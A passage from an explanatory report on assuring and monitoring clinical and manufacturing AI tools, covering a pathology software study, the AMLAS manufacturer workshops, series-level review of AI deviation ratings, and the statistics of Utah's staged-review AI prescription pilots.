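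For 386 cases at two of the hospitals, pathologists had to record a diagnosis before they saw the software's output. They then changed 21 reports (5.4%), usually by revising the cancer grade. Five of the changes could have affected the patient's treatment.

Not all 21 should count as mistakes that the software caught. In one case, a pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area and considered ordering an extra stain, but recorded the case as benign, knowing that the software would check it next. The software flagged the area, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. Without the software, the pathologist might have ordered the stain. Locking in the first diagnosis keeps people from copying the AI's answer, but they can still rely on the AI's later check when they make that diagnosis.

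Browning and colleagues may have undercounted missed cancers, because they compared the software's output with the final report, which a pathologist wrote after seeing that output. If both missed a cancer, the final report said "benign" and the software counted as correct, so the number of cancers that both missed is unknown. In the 386 cases, the software had 11 false negatives. Nine were for a finding that raises suspicion without proving cancer, and the other two were cancers that the pathologists caught.

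The study's most interesting result for the safety case is that pathologists using the software needed immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that helps them decide whether tissue is cancerous, in significantly fewer cases at all three hospitals. The odds of needing it fell by between a half and two thirds. Browning and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it is if the tests were unnecessary. But the safety case lists the stain as a control against both missed cancers and false alarms, so the software reduced the use of one of the controls that the argument depends on. Whoever maintains the safety case should find out whether any of the skipped tests would have caught an error.

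Some of the study's data could replace the team's guesses. Of 1,660 cases registered, the study excluded 14 (0.8%) because of problems with the AI platform, such as slides that failed to upload. Platform problems affected more cases than this, but staff fixed the others and kept those cases in. Even as a minimum, the figure is a better basis for rating the hazard of delayed output than the team's rating of "low".

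The third hospital compared diagnoses before and after AI for only 11 cases, then stopped because entering the data took too long. The time needed to produce evidence is also a problem for manufacturers.

### How two manufacturers argue for safety

In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) asked two companies how York's AMLAS method compared with their own practice. One company made software that helps radiologists read mammograms. The other predicted which patients were most likely to need emergency or other unplanned care, so that its staff could coach them. The researchers chose companies that had deployed their models or were about to, and held three one-hour workshops with each.

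This sample is very small, and it wasn't independent, because people from NHS Digital, York and two companies, Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator, wrote the paper. The workshops didn't fully test AMLAS, since neither company used it to build a new safety case. Both were confident that they could follow its first stage, but they may have underestimated the work because they hadn't tried it.

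Both companies already produced much of the evidence needed to follow AMLAS, but they lacked an explicit chain from a danger to patients, through a safety requirement for the whole service, to a requirement for the model. They set performance targets and treated a model that met them as safe. The company that predicted unplanned care wanted an AUC above 0.80 and no false negatives linked to extreme events such as death. At an AUC of exactly 0.80, the model has a one in five chance of ranking a patient who will need such care below one who won't. Whether that is safe depends on what happens to the patients the model overlooks, which the AUC does not measure.

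The mammogram company found it "difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety", though it added that safety involves more than metrics. Its view is reasonable for decisions about whether to recall a patient, since a missed cancer is a failure of both performance and safety. But an average can hide many missed cancers in one group, such as women with dense breast tissue, just as it can hide missed glass on the vial line.

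In the doctoral thesis *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, Jia (2021) works from hazard to model, which the companies did not do. One of its case studies is a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The hazard was a sudden change in dose. Jia derived safety requirements from the hazard analysis, modified the model, and compared its largest dose changes with those of the original model and the clinicians. The size of a dose change is also a performance figure, but it has an obvious connection to harm.

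The mammogram company runs its model on data from each new site and recalibrates it if the results are poor. Recalibrating can correct for differences between sites, but the company then needs fresh cases from the site for an independent test, because it has used the first ones for tuning. Paige does not adjust its software for individual hospitals, so results from one hospital are easier to apply to the next, but the software can't adapt to an unusual scanner.

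Both companies thought software should fill in most of the logs that AMLAS requires. The company that predicted unplanned care warned that engineers may see safety as extra work that distracts from their main job. It suggested logging only changes to the stages of development that most affect performance. That would save time, but the log could omit a change that harms only one group of patients. The company also wanted tests for unfairness towards particular groups, which would catch some of what the shorter log missed.

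Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare if manufacturers get more guidance, including on when to involve clinicians and how to monitor a model after launch. The workshops covered only two companies, so they can't establish how common these practices are in the industry. They are better evidence of where a competent manufacturer is likely to have a gap, such as a missing link between a metric and a hazard, which a reviewer can look for in any test report.

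### Reviewing single records and reviewing the series

Monitoring after launch matters because some errors become visible only in use. The deviation tool, for example, had no training data from a packaging site and never rated a deviation there "high". According to the Pharmaceutical Online column, the tool read each deviation's description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a rating and content for the corrective action. Approvers therefore saw complete proposals that all looked plausible. Only a periodic review of several months of ratings showed that some should have been "high".

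The approvers may have been perfectly attentive. Suppose that 10% of deviations at the company's other sites get a "high" rating. A single "medium" is then no cause for suspicion, since nine ratings out of ten are "medium" or "low". But the chance of 29 ratings in a row without a "high" is

0.90^29 ≈ 0.047

or just under 5%. A person who reviews the whole series has a reason to investigate that no approver of a single record could have. It is only a reason to investigate, because packaging may really cause fewer serious deviations than sterile filling. To settle that, someone has to go back and read the deviations.

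A review of the series has its own blind spots, as the table shows.

| Error in the ratings | Someone who checks one record | Someone who checks the series |
|---|---|---|
| A rating contradicts its own description | Will probably notice | Will probably miss it among hundreds of others |
| One site never gets a "high" | Cannot see it | Will notice if they sort the ratings by site |
| Every site's ratings are one level too low | May come to accept it as normal | Needs independent ratings for comparison |

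To catch the last kind of error, the company could have experts rate a random sample of deviations without seeing the tool's answer. It should also test the approvers. If they approve every rating, the approval records can't show whether the tool is excellent or the approvers are signing without reading. The company could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong ratings to the queue. According to the column, which was written by a consultant, most teams have far more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently.

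On the vial line, the equivalent of a review by site is a chart of the rejection rate by hour, batch and glass supplier. If the rate dropped sharply on the day the plant changed its washing agent, the chart would show the drop but no single photograph would.

### What staged review can show

Another way to monitor a new system is to check everything at first and less as experience grows. Utah is trying this with an AI from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An earlier Utah pilot covers renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according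 to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

How much would a perfect record at each stage prove? If reviewers find no errors in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases reviewed without an error | Error rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
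| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

As an illustration, not a result from either pilot, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions for every 10,000 patients. That might be tolerable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, but it would be much harder to accept for a drug that can stop the heart.

The calculation also assumes that the physicians recognise every error. If they catch only four out of five, an error rate of up to 0.75% is still possible after 500 reviews without a finding. If the company changes the model partway through, the count should start again unless the company can show that the change doesn't matter.

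Rare problems are the hardest to find this way. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that the AI handles badly, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it. A physician would then have to find the problem by checking the weekly sample, which is slow when the sample is small. A physician who checks 20 prescriptions a week would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of an error that affects 1% of patients.

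Approving a prescription before it goes out can protect the patient from an error, whereas a later review can only detect the error and help to correct it. The change after patient 100 therefore reduces protection, even though each later review can provide as much statistical evidence as an earlier one.

Permission to run such a pilot is also not evidence that the AI is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months but expressly does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI, so another regulator could not rely on it as proof of safety.

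Staged review suits prescriptions because every patient gives the AI a chance to make a mistake. It would work badly for the vial classifier. If one vial in 100,000 contains glass, there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the first 500 does, so inspectors could recheck all 500 and learn almost nothing about whether the classifier catches glass. The manufacturer would learn much more from its weekly challenge test, where every vial has a known defect.
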